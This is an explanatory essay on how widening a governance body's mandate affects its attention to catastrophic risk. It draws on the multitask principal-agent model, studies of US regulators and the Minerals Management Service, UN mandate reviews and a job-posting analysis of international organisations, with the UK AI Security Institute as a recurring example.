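# How broadening a governance body's mandate changes its attention to catastrophic risk

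## What it means to broaden a mandate, and how attention can be measured

A governance body is an organisation through which governments make rules, inspect, test, advise or coordinate action in some field. The World Health Organization does this for health and the International Atomic Energy Agency for nuclear technology. Since 2023 several governments have added bodies for artificial intelligence (AI), including the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI), which ministers renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Such bodies exist partly because of the risk of catastrophes such as a pandemic, a nuclear war or an AI system that people can no longer control. But they rarely work on catastrophe alone. Funders ask for help with more ordinary harms, new member countries have their own needs, and some bodies must also promote the technology they oversee. People who study or run these organisations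 disagree about whether these other responsibilities help or hinder work on the worst dangers.

### Mandate and operational scope

A body's mandate, or remit, is the set of tasks that a law, charter, founding document or minister formally gives it. The UN Secretary-General's *Mandate implementation review* (2025) uses the word for any request or directive for action in the UN Charter or in a resolution or decision of a UN organ. The Secretariat cites nearly 4,000 such documents in its current budgets. A body's principals are the governments, legislatures and other funders that give it tasks and money.

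A body's operational scope is the set of issues that its staff and money go to, and it can drift a long way from the mandate. Liu (2026), in *The Scope Expansion of International Organizations*, compared the two for UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture. On paper, education has been at UNESCO's core since its founding, but the focus on education in its job postings has declined. A former senior leader of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, told Liu that "the mandate of the IMF has not changed". But the list of issues that officials treated as relevant to the economy as a whole kept changing, and it now includes climate and gender.

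Broadening means adding tasks, kinds of harm, powers or member countries while keeping the old ones. Governments broadened the world trade regime in 1995 by creating the World Trade Organization (WTO), which kept the old rules on goods and added rules on services and intellectual property. Substitution exchanges some tasks for others without clearly widening or narrowing the remit. The renaming of AISI was partly a substitution, since ministers set aside questions of bias and added a team on criminal misuse. Narrowing takes tasks away. AISI's predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, had three jobs, and the UK government passed only safety research and testing on to the new institute (*Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, 2023). The ministry kept the other two, which were finding uses for AI in public services and building up the country's AI capabilities.

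In *Measuring the Empowerment of International Organizations*, Heldt and Schmidtke (2017) use "layering" for adding new rules to old ones and "displacement" for replacing the old rules. They also describe change without new text, when members or officials begin to read the existing mandate differently. Anyone who dates a broadening by the vote that approved it may therefore date it years after staff began working to the broader mandate.

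### Catastrophic risk and the absence of events

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a very large scale, and severe-risk work is a body's work to prevent or prepare for such harm. Legal definitions differ on how large the harm must be. In the U.S. Code, Congress reserved "global catastrophic risk" for events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", such as severe pandemics, nuclear war and supervolcanoes. California's SB 53, a law on developers of the most advanced AI (archived in AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), sets a far lower threshold. It covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage, if an advanced model contributes to it in one of several listed ways. Testing whether AI can carry out a billion-dollar cyberattack unaided therefore counts as severe-risk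 work under California's definition, but probably not under the federal one.

AI safety researchers also disagree about the boundary. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) uses the term "Catastrophic Conception" for the common practice of defining the field around catastrophic harm from future systems. By contrast, *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) draws on the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive risks, such as a takeover by a rogue AI, and accumulative risks, in which smaller harms build up until a society collapses. If accumulative risks count as catastrophic, a body that takes on labour markets may still be working on catastrophic risk. But almost any new task could then count as such work, and broadening a mandate could never dilute it. Comparing attention over time therefore requires a narrower definition of catastrophic risk, fixed before anyone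 looks at the figures.

Even with the definition settled, successful prevention is hard to observe. In a lecture reported by Epidemiology Monitor (2014), the physician Harvey Fineberg said that it creates an absence of events, and "we count what occurs, not what does not". Marginal Revolution's *The Prophet's Paradox* (2025) gives the example of the ozone layer. One reason the predicted disaster never came was that governments acted on the warnings of the 1980s, but a critic cited its absence as evidence that the warnings were exaggerated.

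Years without a disaster are weak evidence that a body is reducing the risk. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening in any given year, ten years will pass without it about 90% of the time, even with no prevention. Halving the risk would be a major achievement, but it would raise that figure only to about 95%, a difference too small to detect from the record of one decade.

This leaves room for claims that nobody can check. New York State's Department of Labor publicised more than $36 billion in "prevented fraud", but *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) reports that the department could not document the figure when the State Comptroller's auditors asked for evidence. It also affects what politicians are willing to fund. Using American data on disasters, spending and elections, Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, found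 that voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but not for preparedness, although they estimated that a dollar of preparedness was worth about $15 in avoided damage. Later research suggests that voters care more about preparedness than this finding implies. In the survey behind *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, the median respondent allocated about 48% of disaster money to preparedness, and the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* argues that legislators underrate the public's interest. However, people's survey answers may not match how they vote.

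### Budgets, staff and outputs

Nobody can count averted disasters, so researchers instead look at a body's inputs (budget and staff) and its visible outputs (published or delivered work). These measure different things. *Unpriced Internal Externalities and Structural Inefficiency in Organizations* (2026) warns against treating managers' attention, staff hours and spending as interchangeable.

Budgets are the easiest measure of attention to find. They are most informative where funding is earmarked, meaning that the body may spend it only on the funder's stated purpose. About 80% of the UN system's money in 2023 came from voluntary contributions, and donors earmarked over 85% of that. But a budget line does not show how staff spend their time, and it misses tasks that arrive with no money attached. In 2024 more than 15% of General Assembly resolutions called for new activities "within existing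 resources", according to the UN Secretary-General, and such resolutions are over four times as prevalent as in 2000. A body that receives one has less time for its other work and no increase in its budget. The UN General Assembly's *Mandate creation, implementation and review for an efficient and effective United Nations* (2026) states that mandates "shall be resourced", but also encourages the Secretary-General to absorb costs within existing resources "where appropriate".

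Head counts are a closer measure of the work a body does, but they don't show skill. Ten policy officers look the same in a staffing table as ten people who can test whether a model helps with building a pathogen. Staff numbers can also rise while a body falls behind on its tasks. The secretariat of the trade regime before the WTO began with ten people, and the WTO had 645 permanent staff in 2015. Yet Heldt and Schmidtke judge that the WTO has become less powerful in individual areas, because the number of trade issues grew faster than its resources.

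Finding out who works on what is harder. Agencies often give no breakdown, so researchers have to assume one. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) estimated how many people various agencies employ on audits. Where it had no better information, it divided an agency's staff evenly among its tasks, with double weight for laboratory work. This is reasonable for a rough estimate of size but useless for studying dilution, because adding a task automatically lowers the estimates for the others. If an agency with sixty staff goes from three equally weighted tasks to four, the estimate for each task falls from twenty people to fifteen, whatever the staff are actually doing.

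Liu found a better source in job postings, which describe actual duties and which governments rarely try to influence. Personnel officers told Liu that internal rules hold staff to the duties in the posting. The dataset contains 630,500 postings from 234 international organisations between 2007 and 2024, and a language model trained on hand-labelled examples sorted each into one or more of 27 categories. A job that covers three subjects still counts as a third of each, but this even split is made within single jobs, not across a whole agency.

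Much severe-risk work never reaches the public, so counts of publications and other outputs miss it, although they have the advantage of measuring finished work. The AI Safety Institute keeps its testing methods confidential and aims to publish only "a select portion" of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national-security material. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), the institute's first public overview of the most advanced AI systems appeared in December 2025 and drew on two years of testing. The AI Security Institute also lists exercises and briefings with national security partners among its work, which a count of papers would miss. Under California's SB 53, companies' reports of critical safety incidents are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders will see only an anonymized annual summary, starting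 in 2027.

Output counts can also make a body look better than it is. The UN Secretariat published more than 1,100 reports in 2024, and nearly 65% of them had fewer than 2,000 downloads each. The UN General Assembly has now committed to reviewing "outcomes and impact, rather than only activities and outputs". That standard is sensible for a vaccination programme but much harder to apply to preventing war, where the successful outcome is that no war breaks out.

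### Share and level

Each of these measures can be read as a share, the fraction of a body's resources that goes to a task, or as a level, the absolute amount. The two can move in opposite directions, so a critic and a defender of a broader mandate can both cite correct figures. Suppose a body spends its whole budget of £50 million on severe risks. Ministers then give it other tasks as well and raise the budget to £120 million, of which half goes to severe risks. The share has halved, from 100% to 50%, while spending on severe risks has risen from £50 million to £60 million.

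Severe-risk spending rises only if its share of the budget stays above 50/120, or about 42%. At 40%, it would be £48 million, £2 million less than before, even though the organisation would be much larger. Even if spending rose to £60 million, it would hire fewer AI specialists than £50 million did if their pay went up by more than a fifth over the same period.

Liu reports shares of postings because the raw number fluctuates with recruitment rounds. To judge how staffing for each subject changed in absolute terms, Liu compared the shares with the growth of total staff, which averaged about 3% a year, and concluded that new subjects had at least partly displaced old ones. If total staff grows by 3% in a year and a subject's share falls from 50% to 45%, that subject loses about 7% of its staff.

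### The problem of cause

If the level of attention to catastrophic risk rises after a body's mandate broadens, the broadening may have had nothing to do with it. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By April 2023 the UK had announced the Frontier AI Taskforce, with an initial £100 million, and that November the government turned it into a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute (AISI). In AISI's founding document, the minister responsible, Michelle Donelan, called ChatGPT's release "a Sputnik moment for humanity". Alarm at that release led to both the new remit and the new money, so a simple before-and-after comparison would wrongly treat the remit as the cause of the money. A growing budget can also lead to a broader mandate, because a body with more money is a convenient place to put new tasks. The founding document described AISI's testing priorities as "likely to expand" as the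 institute grew.

A better comparison needs a second body that went through the same scare but kept its old mandate. Suppose two agencies each spend £50 million on severe risks beforehand. Afterwards, the one with the wider remit spends £60 million and the one with the unchanged remit spends £70 million. The broadened agency's spending has risen by £10 million, but it is probably £10 million lower than it would have been under the old remit. Economists call this a difference-in-differences design. It is valid only if the two agencies' spending would otherwise have changed by the same amount, so several years of earlier figures are valuable for checking whether their spending used to move together.

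Liu used the design to study how international organisations took up AI after ChatGPT, with 24 organisations whose subjects lie far from AI, such as the Interafrican Bureau for Animal Resources, as the comparison group. This comparison removes general trends in hiring, but the study measures how a shock changes a body's scope rather than how a wider scope changes its work on severe risks. Measuring the latter would require a comparison group as alarmed by the danger as the bodies whose mandates widened. Such a group is hard to find among government AI institutes, which are few and young and mostly reacted to the same events at about the same time. The next best option is to study a change of mandate whose timing had little to do with the danger, such as one that follows an election, although elections also affect budgets.

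### Dilution and stronger backing

The charge of dilution often comes from principals, who call it "mission creep". In 2025 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, complained that climate, gender and social policy were crowding out the IMF's core work and said "we must make the IMF the IMF again". Officials from both parties have made this complaint. Jay Shambaugh, a Treasury official in the Biden administration, which supported international cooperation on climate, had said in 2023 that the IMF "should not be experts on climate issues". One of Liu's interviewees described how dilution happened inside the Fund, saying that new climate economists were "blocking the hiring pipeline" and that the Fund was no longer hiring traditional macroeconomists.

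On catastrophic risk, people who hold this view argue from the stakes. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, which itself favours a wider agenda, describes a popular argument that AI safety should deal only with existential risks because they have the highest stakes. Few people can do the technical work. If managers move some of them to consumer fraud or labour markets, less of that work gets done, and no visible event will reveal the loss.

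Managers of these bodies more often make the case that a broader mandate brings stronger backing. A former senior IMF official told Liu that the organisation went into climate and health because its leaders "always need to be relevant". In the 2000s, when few countries wanted to borrow, the managing director Dominique Strauss-Kahn said it had to "keep the IMF relevant", and senior officials pushed into trade and oil. A senior leader at the International Labour Organization defended climate work by saying "we must think about the future of the ILO". Applied to catastrophic risk, the argument is that a body which guards only against rare disasters has little to show its funders in most years. Everyday services give funders a reason to keep paying for the staff, laboratories and contacts that severe-risk work also needs, and half of a large, secure budget may do more for that work than all of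 a small one that the next minister can cancel. None of these officials was talking about a body whose main business is catastrophe, so we still need evidence that their argument applies to an AI institute.

Both claims can be true of the same agency, as they are of the one that grew to £120 million. They conflict on whether severe-risk work ends up with more or less money and skilled staff than it would have had if the mandate had stayed narrow.

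## Why tasks that are hard to measure lose out when others are added

When a body gets a new task without enough new staff, its managers have to cut back on something else. An economic theory predicts that they will cut work whose results are hard to measure, and an averted catastrophe is among the hardest results to measure. The theory was first developed to explain how companies pay people, so applying it to government agencies requires some care.

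### The multitask model

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, wanted to explain why employers often pay a fixed wage even when they could tie pay to results. One of their examples was the American dispute over paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, and to drill the basic skills on standardised tests.

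In the model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, and effort has a personal cost. For each task, the employer sees only a signal, equal to the effort plus a random error, and pays a fixed sum plus a rate for each unit of signal. The worker adds effort to each task until the cost of another unit equals the rate for that task. Anticipating this, the employer chooses the rates that produce the most value after subtracting the cost of the worker's effort and of the risk the worker bears because pay depends partly on random error.

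If effort on one task does not affect the cost of effort on another, the best rate for each task is

α = B / (1 + r·c·σ²)

Here B is the value of one more unit of effort, r is the worker's dislike of risk, c is how quickly extra effort becomes more burdensome, and σ² is the variance of the error in the signal. If the signal is perfect (σ² = 0), the best pay rate is the full value B. If r·c·σ² equals 1, the best rate is half of B, and it approaches zero as the noise increases further.

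Competition for time adds a second effect. Suppose a test measures basic skills without error and nothing measures higher-order thinking, which teachers still teach to some extent because they care about it. The best rate for basic skills is then

α₁ = B₁ − k·B₂

where B₁ and B₂ are the values of basic-skills and higher-order teaching, and k is the amount of higher-order teaching that a teacher gives up for each extra unit of basic skills. If both kinds of teaching are worth 1 and k is 0.6, the employer should pay only 0.4 for basic skills, although the test is perfect. If k is 1, the best rate is zero, which means a fixed wage. Where workers care only about their total hours, any reward at all for the measured task draws all their effort away from the unmeasured one.

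How strongly an employer should reward one task therefore depends on how well the employer can measure competing tasks. An employer can safely add a well-measured task to a poorly measured job by keeping the reward for the new task weak. But a minister who has just asked for the new task is unlikely to reward it weakly.

### An illustration with staff-days

This illustration uses invented numbers. A body has 100 staff-days, and its managers divide them among tasks to maximize the sum of a·√t, where t is the days spent on a task and a is the credit managers get for it. The square root means the first days on a task achieve more than later ones. One is a visible task, such as answering ministers' requests, with a = 1. The other is catastrophe prevention, with a = 0.5 because funders can barely see its results.

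Suppose a manager has 100 days to divide among tasks and earns credit of a√t for spending t days on a task, where a is larger when the results are easier to see. The manager earns the most credit when one more day would add the same amount, a/(2√t), on every task, so the days spent on each task are proportional to a². If a is 1 for a visible task and 0.5 for prevention, the visible task gets 80 days and prevention gets 20. Adding a second visible task with a = 1 cuts prevention from a fifth of the total to a ninth.

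| Case | Total days | First visible task | Second visible task | Prevention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original mandate | 100 | 80 | none | 20 |
| Task added, same staff | 100 | 44 | 44 | 11 |
| Task added, more staff | 180 | 80 | 80 | 20 |

The body needs 80% more staff-days, or 180 in total, before prevention gets back to 20 days. A funder who raises staffing by half, to 150 days, can truthfully say that the body has grown, even though prevention has dropped to about 17 days. At 180 days, prevention's share is still only 11%.

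Prevention was short of staff even before the second task was added. If prevention is worth as much as the visible work, it should have had 50 days from the start and 33 once the task was added. Funders could also keep prevention at 20 days without paying for new staff by raising the credit for it from 0.5 to about 0.71.

### When an added task helps

So far we have assumed that a day spent on one task contributes nothing to another. Suppose instead that the new task uses the same data, equipment or skills as prevention, as when a laboratory that tracks seasonal flu can also spot a new virus. If each day on the new task also yields half a day's worth of prevention, managers put about 65 days into it, 35 into the old visible task and none into prevention alone. The body still gets about 32 days' worth of prevention, compared with the original 20. An outsider who counted dedicated prevention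 staff would find none and wrongly conclude that prevention had stopped.

The overlap has to be large, though. If a day on the new task does only a quarter of a day's prevention, the total comes to about 15 days. To break even, each day on the new task has to do just under a third of a day's prevention.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, overlap between two tasks helps only if doing one makes the other easier for the worker. It makes no difference whether the results are more valuable together. Pointing out that both tasks serve public safety therefore doesn't show that a broader mandate will avoid diluting attention to prevention. Its defenders would have to show that the new work makes prevention easier to do.

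Staff who value prevention for its own sake can protect it too. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy working up to a point, and that within this range workers on a fixed wage will divide their time however the employer asks. A director can then get 20 days of prevention by asking for them, as long as nobody strongly rewards the visible task. Motivation helps less if such a reward exists. Suppose the staff's own concern raises *a* for prevention from 0.5 to 0.71. Prevention then starts at 33 days, and the second visible task cuts it to 20. Motivated staff do more prevention under either mandate, but the new task still reduces it unless the broader mandate attracts people who care more about prevention.

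### Why agencies seldom correct the neglect

*Too Many Things to Do* (Biber 2009) applies this reasoning to US federal agencies, with Congress as the principal. Congress cannot pay an agency per unit of output, but it can call the agency's head to an unpleasant hearing, change its budget, or widen or narrow its jurisdiction. These rewards and punishments are cruder than pay and take up legislators' time. Biber still expects agencies to do too much work that is easy to measure and too little that is hard to measure and interferes with it. This can happen even when officials are hardworking and independent of industry. They may even share Congress's aims, as long as Congress is unsure that they do and judges them by measured results.

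An agency in this position has a reason to find better measures, but sometimes none exist or they cost too much. Counting a rare and secretive species may be impossible. People also disagree about what makes land a wilderness, so estimates of how much Utah has ranged from 3.4 million to over 9 million acres. In the 1980s, one researcher estimated that tracking one major bird species in one national forest would cost more than $1 million a year.

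Agencies also have reasons to stay with one mission. They pay less than private employers, so they recruit people who believe in a particular cause or belong to a particular profession. Staff also have reason to prefer a narrow, measurable goal, because they have trouble proving their worth to a future employer when nobody can measure their results. Biber cites the political scientist James Q. Wilson's observation that the FBI long concentrated on bank robberies and kidnappings, which were easier to investigate and prosecute than drug distribution and other organised crime.

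The US Forest Service is Biber's main case. Congress first told it to protect watersheds and produce timber, then in 1960 and 1976 added or strengthened duties on wildlife, recreation, soil and scenery. The Service still increased timber production through the late 1970s and 1980s, and was slow to gather information on the spotted owl after biologists warned that logging old forests threatened the bird. In a 1990 survey, its employees said it focused heavily on timber. Biber acknowledges that President Reagan and the congressional appropriations committees were pushing for more timber at the time, so measurement was not the only cause.

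Timber was both the Forest Service's old mission and its easiest one to measure, so habit and measurability both favoured it. This complicates the comparison with a body founded to prevent catastrophes, whose old mission is the hard one to measure. Such a body's habits and choice of recruits may protect prevention for some years after it takes on a visible task, until new hiring changes the staff.

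Biber weighs several remedies. Congress can take decisions back, but then it loses the time it saved by delegating. It can split the agency, or order it to develop better measures, which staff may resist. It can also bring in a second agency. If that agency may only comment, the arrangement adds little burden, but the comments are easy to ignore. A veto gives the second agency more force but leads to more delay and litigation. Under the Endangered Species Act, for example, federal agencies must consult the Fish and Wildlife Service to ensure that their actions do not drive a species extinct, and private groups can sue to enforce this. None of these remedies makes it possible to observe a disaster that was averted, although a second agency can at least check that the preventive work was done.

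### The record of US regulators with other jobs

In the Harvard dissertation *Structured to Fail?* (2012), the political scientist Christopher Carrigan tested whether agencies with mixed duties do worse. Carrigan used scores from the Program Assessment Rating Tool, with which the White House budget office graded nearly every federal programme between 2002 and 2008. Carrigan took only the part of each grade that measured whether a programme had met its goals, on a scale from 0 to 100, and averaged it by agency, giving more weight to programmes with more funding.

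The sample covers 1,062 programmes in 144 agencies. The 38 agencies that combined regulation with another function, such as handing out grants or providing services, scored 47.9 on average, against 56.9 for the other 106. After controlling for agency funding and for whether an agency leaned liberal or conservative, Carrigan estimated a gap of 9.5 points, or about 20% of the average mixed agency's score. The true gap could plausibly be between about 2 and 17 points. A comparison among agencies within the same department also gave a gap of 9.5 points.

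Mixed agencies did about equally badly on both functions, scoring 49.0 for their regulatory programmes and 48.2 for the rest. If they were diverting effort from one function to the other, we would expect them to do well on one and badly on the other. Their scores also did not depend on how much of the budget went to regulation. Confusion about priorities explains a little of the gap between mixed agencies and others. Staff in mixed agencies were less likely to strongly agree that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, and controlling for this reduced the gap by about 14%.

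The equal scores look more like a general loss of direction than one task gaining at another's expense. The computer simulations in *Hoping for A to Z While Rewarding Only A* produced a similar result. When simulated organisations had to satisfy many weakly related goals at once, their members could not find changes that improved results across all of them, and performance stopped improving. It improved again when the organisations concentrated on a few of the goals. Doing the same is risky for a body that oversees catastrophic risk, because managers may set aside the goals that nobody can measure.

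Carrigan's figures compare different agencies over the same period, so they do not show that any agency got worse after receiving a new task. Agencies with mixed duties may simply have harder jobs. The graders worked for George W. Bush and gave noticeably higher marks to agencies with a conservative reputation, which is why Carrigan controlled for politics. A safety programme can also meet its inspection target while missing the danger, so these agencies could neglect prevention without lowering their scores.

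The effect also depends on which functions an agency combines. Carrigan repeated the test for six kinds of non-regulatory programme, such as grants, loans and research. Agencies performed significantly worse when they mixed one kind, services that federal employees provide directly, with other work, but he found no significant penalty for the other five. A follow-up, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (Carrigan, 2018), found that agencies with more programmes perform worse, largely because they are more likely to have to support and restrain the same people or companies. On this evidence, asking a safety regulator to promote the industry it regulates is more dangerous than giving it a second hazard to regulate.

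### The Minerals Management Service

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), a US Interior Department agency, had that kind of mandate. It leased the seabed to oil companies, regulated the safety of their drilling, and collected the government's royalties from oil and gas. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig caught fire in the Gulf of Mexico, and about 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped. A month later the Interior Secretary, Ken Salazar, announced the agency's break-up, saying it had "three distinct and conflicting missions". Critics argued that MMS had been lenient with the companies because stricter rules would have meant less drilling and less revenue.

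Carrigan's case study begins with why these jobs were combined. Until 1982, two agencies shared the offshore work, and a congressional committee blamed the division for neglect, duplication and turf wars. One of the agencies, the US Geological Survey, also collected royalties, so badly that the government was losing several hundred million dollars a year. This failure fits the multitask model poorly, because money is among the easiest things to measure. The Survey was a scientific agency with little interest in accounting, so the profession of its staff seems to have mattered more than how easily the task could be measured.

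The founders of MMS tried to avoid a repeat by keeping its two divisions apart. Revenue staff worked mainly in Colorado and offshore staff mainly around the Gulf. In 2008 Colorado had 56% of the agency's accounting and budget staff and 5% of its engineers and investigators, while Louisiana had 69% of the engineers and investigators and almost no accountants. Carrigan doubts that inspectors on the Gulf coast were thinking about royalties. The revenue division was also the one constantly in trouble, which is evidence against the idea that MMS had sacrificed safety to get the revenue work right. From 1986 to 2009, Congress's audit office published 34 reports mainly about revenue collection and seven mainly about offshore energy.

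The combination may have harmed safety through the budget instead. Missing royalties led to audits, protests and hearings, and Congress responded with more money for revenue collection. Between 1983 and 1997, the revenue division's staff grew by 48%, while the offshore division's fell by 22%. Funding for offshore regulation dropped by 24% after inflation. Carrigan counted the hearings, other than budget hearings, at which MMS staff testified between 1998 and 2009. Sixteen dealt with revenue and none with offshore regulation. This is close to what the multitask model predicts, except that resources went to the task with a visible failure, while in the model they go to the task with visible success.

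The evidence for this explanation is suggestive at best. It comes from 27 years of budgets at one agency, and part of the offshore cut may reflect the drilling bans that followed the 1989 Exxon Valdez tanker spill. The regulatory budget also grew by 28% between 1997 and 2009, after Congress let MMS keep some of its rental income, so pressure on the budget had eased well before the disaster. Offshore spills were historically low until the agency's last year, which gave legislators little reason to ask questions.

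Leasing and safety regulation, by contrast, sat together in the offshore division and their staff worked closely, so Carrigan accepts that the conditions for conflict existed there. Some agency scientists said managers overruled their warnings about environmental risks. MMS began discussing safety management systems with the industry in 1991, but the resulting standard stayed voluntary until after the break-up. Carrigan attributes the tilt towards drilling mainly to presidents, Congress and a public that wanted more domestic oil. A separate safety agency would have faced the same pressure.

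Carrigan concludes that combining functions can still be better than dividing them, even though mixed agencies score worse on average. MMS should be compared with several agencies doing the same connected work, since a single environmental study could inform decisions about where to drill, whom to lease to and what to require of leaseholders. Royalties provide some evidence. On land, where three bureaus had to pass data to one another, an official review in 2007 found errors, delays and extra costs. The reviewers judged coordination simpler offshore, where MMS did everything. But the two divisions of MMS also failed to share corrected production figures, so keeping them apart caused problems too. Nobody has measured how any of these arrangements affected the number of accidents.

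The Department of the Interior finished the break-up in October 2011, with one office for revenue, one bureau for leasing and one for safety. In April 2026, it announced that it would partly reverse the break-up by merging the leasing and safety bureaus into a new Marine Minerals Administration (Sabin Center for Climate Change Law, *DOI Announces New Agency Unifying BOEM and BSEE*, 2026). *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reported in July that the merger was final. The department argues that the two bureaus already share regional offices, and that a single body will have lower overheads, make better use of its experts and improve safety.

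Democratic lawmakers have asked Congress's audit office to investigate the offshore agency reorganization. They fear that Interior is "collapsing the firewall" between development and safety, according to *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, from Rep. Huffman's office. They also object to Interior adding leases for seabed minerals while proposing to cut the two bureaus' combined staff by 20%. In the staff-day illustration, a cut of that size on top of a second visible task would leave prevention with about 9 days out of 80. If safety does get worse, it will be hard to tell whether the merger, the new task or the staff cut caused it.

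## Who pushes a body into new work: funders, states and its own staff

The multitask model assumes that somebody has already added a task. In an international organisation, this may be member states who vote for new work, senior managers who think it will keep the organisation relevant, or a donor who offers to pay for a particular project. Who adds the task affects whether money and staff come with it, and therefore how much time is left for severe-risk work. Most of the research concerns aid, climate and finance, so its lessons for catastrophic risk are indirect.

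### Instructions from member states

Member states add tasks, or mandates, by passing resolutions. In March 2025 the UN Secretary-General launched the UN80 reform programme, which included a review of these mandates. The United Nations' *Report of the Mandate Implementation Review* counts more than 40,000 resolutions, decisions and presidential statements since 1946. About 50 citations in the UN's current budgets refer to mandates that look defunct, such as the Millennium Development Goals, which ended in 2015.

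The list of UN mandates grows because governments seldom remove any. More than 85% of active mandates contain no instructions for reviewing or ending them. Over 30% of the subjects of General Assembly resolutions in 1990 were still the subject of resolutions in 2024. Resolutions from the three main UN organs have also become longer, and now average more than 3,000 words, nearly three times as many as thirty years ago. About half of active mandates assign a task to a specific UN body, so a manager cannot easily drop the task or hand it to a better-placed agency.

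Several offices often work from the same mandate. About half of the development mandates in the Secretariat's budget are cited by more than one office, as are about a third of those in peace and security. This is not necessarily wasteful, because the offices may divide the work sensibly. But the reviewers also found many offices carrying out the same functions, such as collecting statistics and giving policy advice.

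Funding has not kept up with the added work. The UN's regular budget, which member states are obliged to fund, has been largely flat since 2020 and makes up only about 5% of the UN system's resources. The UN spreads it over hundreds of programmes and subprogrammes, some with as few as three staff. In 2024 the Secretariat spent more than $360 million on the direct costs of meetings and reports, equal to over 10% of the regular budget. When the General Assembly adds work "within existing resources", managers face the same problem as the body in the staff-day illustration that received a second visible task but still had only 100 days.

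The reviewers propose that governments stop adding tasks unless they fund them or drop others. An earlier review in 2006 tried to examine mandates one by one and became unmanageable. The problems it identified, including the gap between mandates and money, have since worsened.

### Managers in search of relevance

Resolutions explain only part of the work these organisations take on. Liu argues that senior officials often initiate new work themselves, because they want secure jobs and worthwhile work. Both depend on the continued interest of the "major principal", the member state whose support matters most. The United States has long been the largest donor to the UN as a whole. Its assessed share of the regular budget for 2026 was 22%, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Much Does the U.S. Fund the United Nations?* In his second term, however, President Trump has cut US funding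 and withdrawn from major agencies. Officials who fear such losses have a reason to move into subjects the major principal cares about before anyone tells them to.

In 2025 Liu held 14 interviews, almost all with current or former staff. The interviewees had worked at 11 organisations between them, and half had held senior posts. They traced most new work to offices for leadership, strategy, fundraising and external relations. At the World Bank, junior staff could explore subjects that interested them, but managers screened their proposals against the priorities of the major principal. At the Caribbean Development Bank, many member states and the bank's own staff wanted more projects with private companies, but Canada wasn't interested, and the idea was very hard to get onto the agenda. The bank has increasingly worked on gender, which Canada did care about.

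Nine of the 14 interviews concerned the IMF or the International Labour Organization, so they provide limited evidence about international organisations in general. People in lower and operational posts also reported less political pressure, so the findings depend partly on who was interviewed.

A longer history, that of the UN Development Programme (UNDP), supports the same conclusion. Member states created UNDP in 1965 with no environmental mandate, and *Moving beyond Mandates* (2024) draws on more than fifty interviews to explain how it came to work on climate change. UNDP's heads made the main decisions. William Draper, a former banker who led it from 1986 to 1993, saw the environment as future business and set up its first environmental unit. Kemal Derviş, who arrived in 2005, spent two years working out a position with his staff before making climate the focus of a speech to the executive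 board. The board added adaptation to climate change to UNDP's strategy in 2008. Helen Clark then made climate a top priority, and by October 2013 UNDP had 193 adaptation projects, up from none in the early 2000s.

Mark Malloch-Brown, who became UNDP's administrator in 1999 during a financial crisis, thought the organisation was trying to do too much. He disbanded its forestry programme, cut environmental posts at headquarters and concentrated on poverty and governance. The board broadly supported him, as it later supported Derviş and Clark when they expanded UNDP's work. Public records contain no sign that states started any of these changes, although governments may have applied pressure in private meetings.

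Researchers at the Geneva Graduate Institute are testing a similar explanation in another field. Their project, *How International Bureaucrats Shape Bioethics*, examines how officials at UNESCO, the World Health Organization and the Food and Agriculture Organization brought their agencies into the ethics of medicine and biology.

### Evidence from job postings

We can't learn from interviews how common this is, so Liu also analysed the dataset of 630,500 job postings. Liu labelled 3,106 of them by hand and used these to train an existing language model, RoBERTa, to classify the rest by subject. The training helped the model distinguish a job in climate policy from one whose description only mentions sustainable development. The model was 95% accurate on hand-labelled postings held back for testing. Liu measured an organisation's focus on a subject as that subject's average share of the work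 described in its postings.

Liu then studied the periods after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and around the negotiation of the Paris climate agreement in 2015, excluding organisations that already specialised in the relevant subject. For each remaining organisation, Liu treated the member with the largest economy as the major principal and checked whether that country gave the subject more attention in its UN General Assembly speeches after the event. Organisations whose work has little to do with the subject served as the comparison group.

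Liu ran a separate test using Donald Trump's election in November 2016. Climate change was as serious as before, but the US government was about to lose interest in it. Liu compared organisations in which the United States is the largest economy with organisations led by other states.

| Event | Organisations | Change in focus of new postings |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2022 | Major principal more interested in AI | Up 23.7 points (AI and telecommunications) |
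| ChatGPT, 2022 | Major principal no more interested | No significant change |
| Paris talks, 2015 | Major principal more interested in climate | Up 27.5 points |
| Paris talks, 2015 | Major principal no more interested | No significant change |
| US election, 2016 | US-led development organisations | Down 26.1 points |
| US election, 2016 | All US-led organisations | Down 8.6 points (not significant) |

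These are very large changes for organisations whose formal mandates hardly moved. Most of the climate jobs were mid-level or senior, and most were for medium or long terms, so managers were making more than a short-term gesture. The response to ChatGPT was also stronger where the leading state's economy was much bigger than those of the other powerful members.

The AI result is weaker than it looks. Liu combined AI with telecommunications because few postings dealt with AI itself. AI made up less than 0.2% of the work in new postings across all organisations, so most of the 23.7 points must be other digital work. The contrast between the interested and uninterested groups also depends partly on how Liu classified governments. American, Chinese and Indonesian speeches all mentioned AI, but Liu counted these countries as uninterested, in the American case because Washington preferred to leave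 oversight to its own agencies and to industry. For climate, Liu found no change among the other organisations, but had only 36 hand-labelled observations, too few to rule out a sizeable change.

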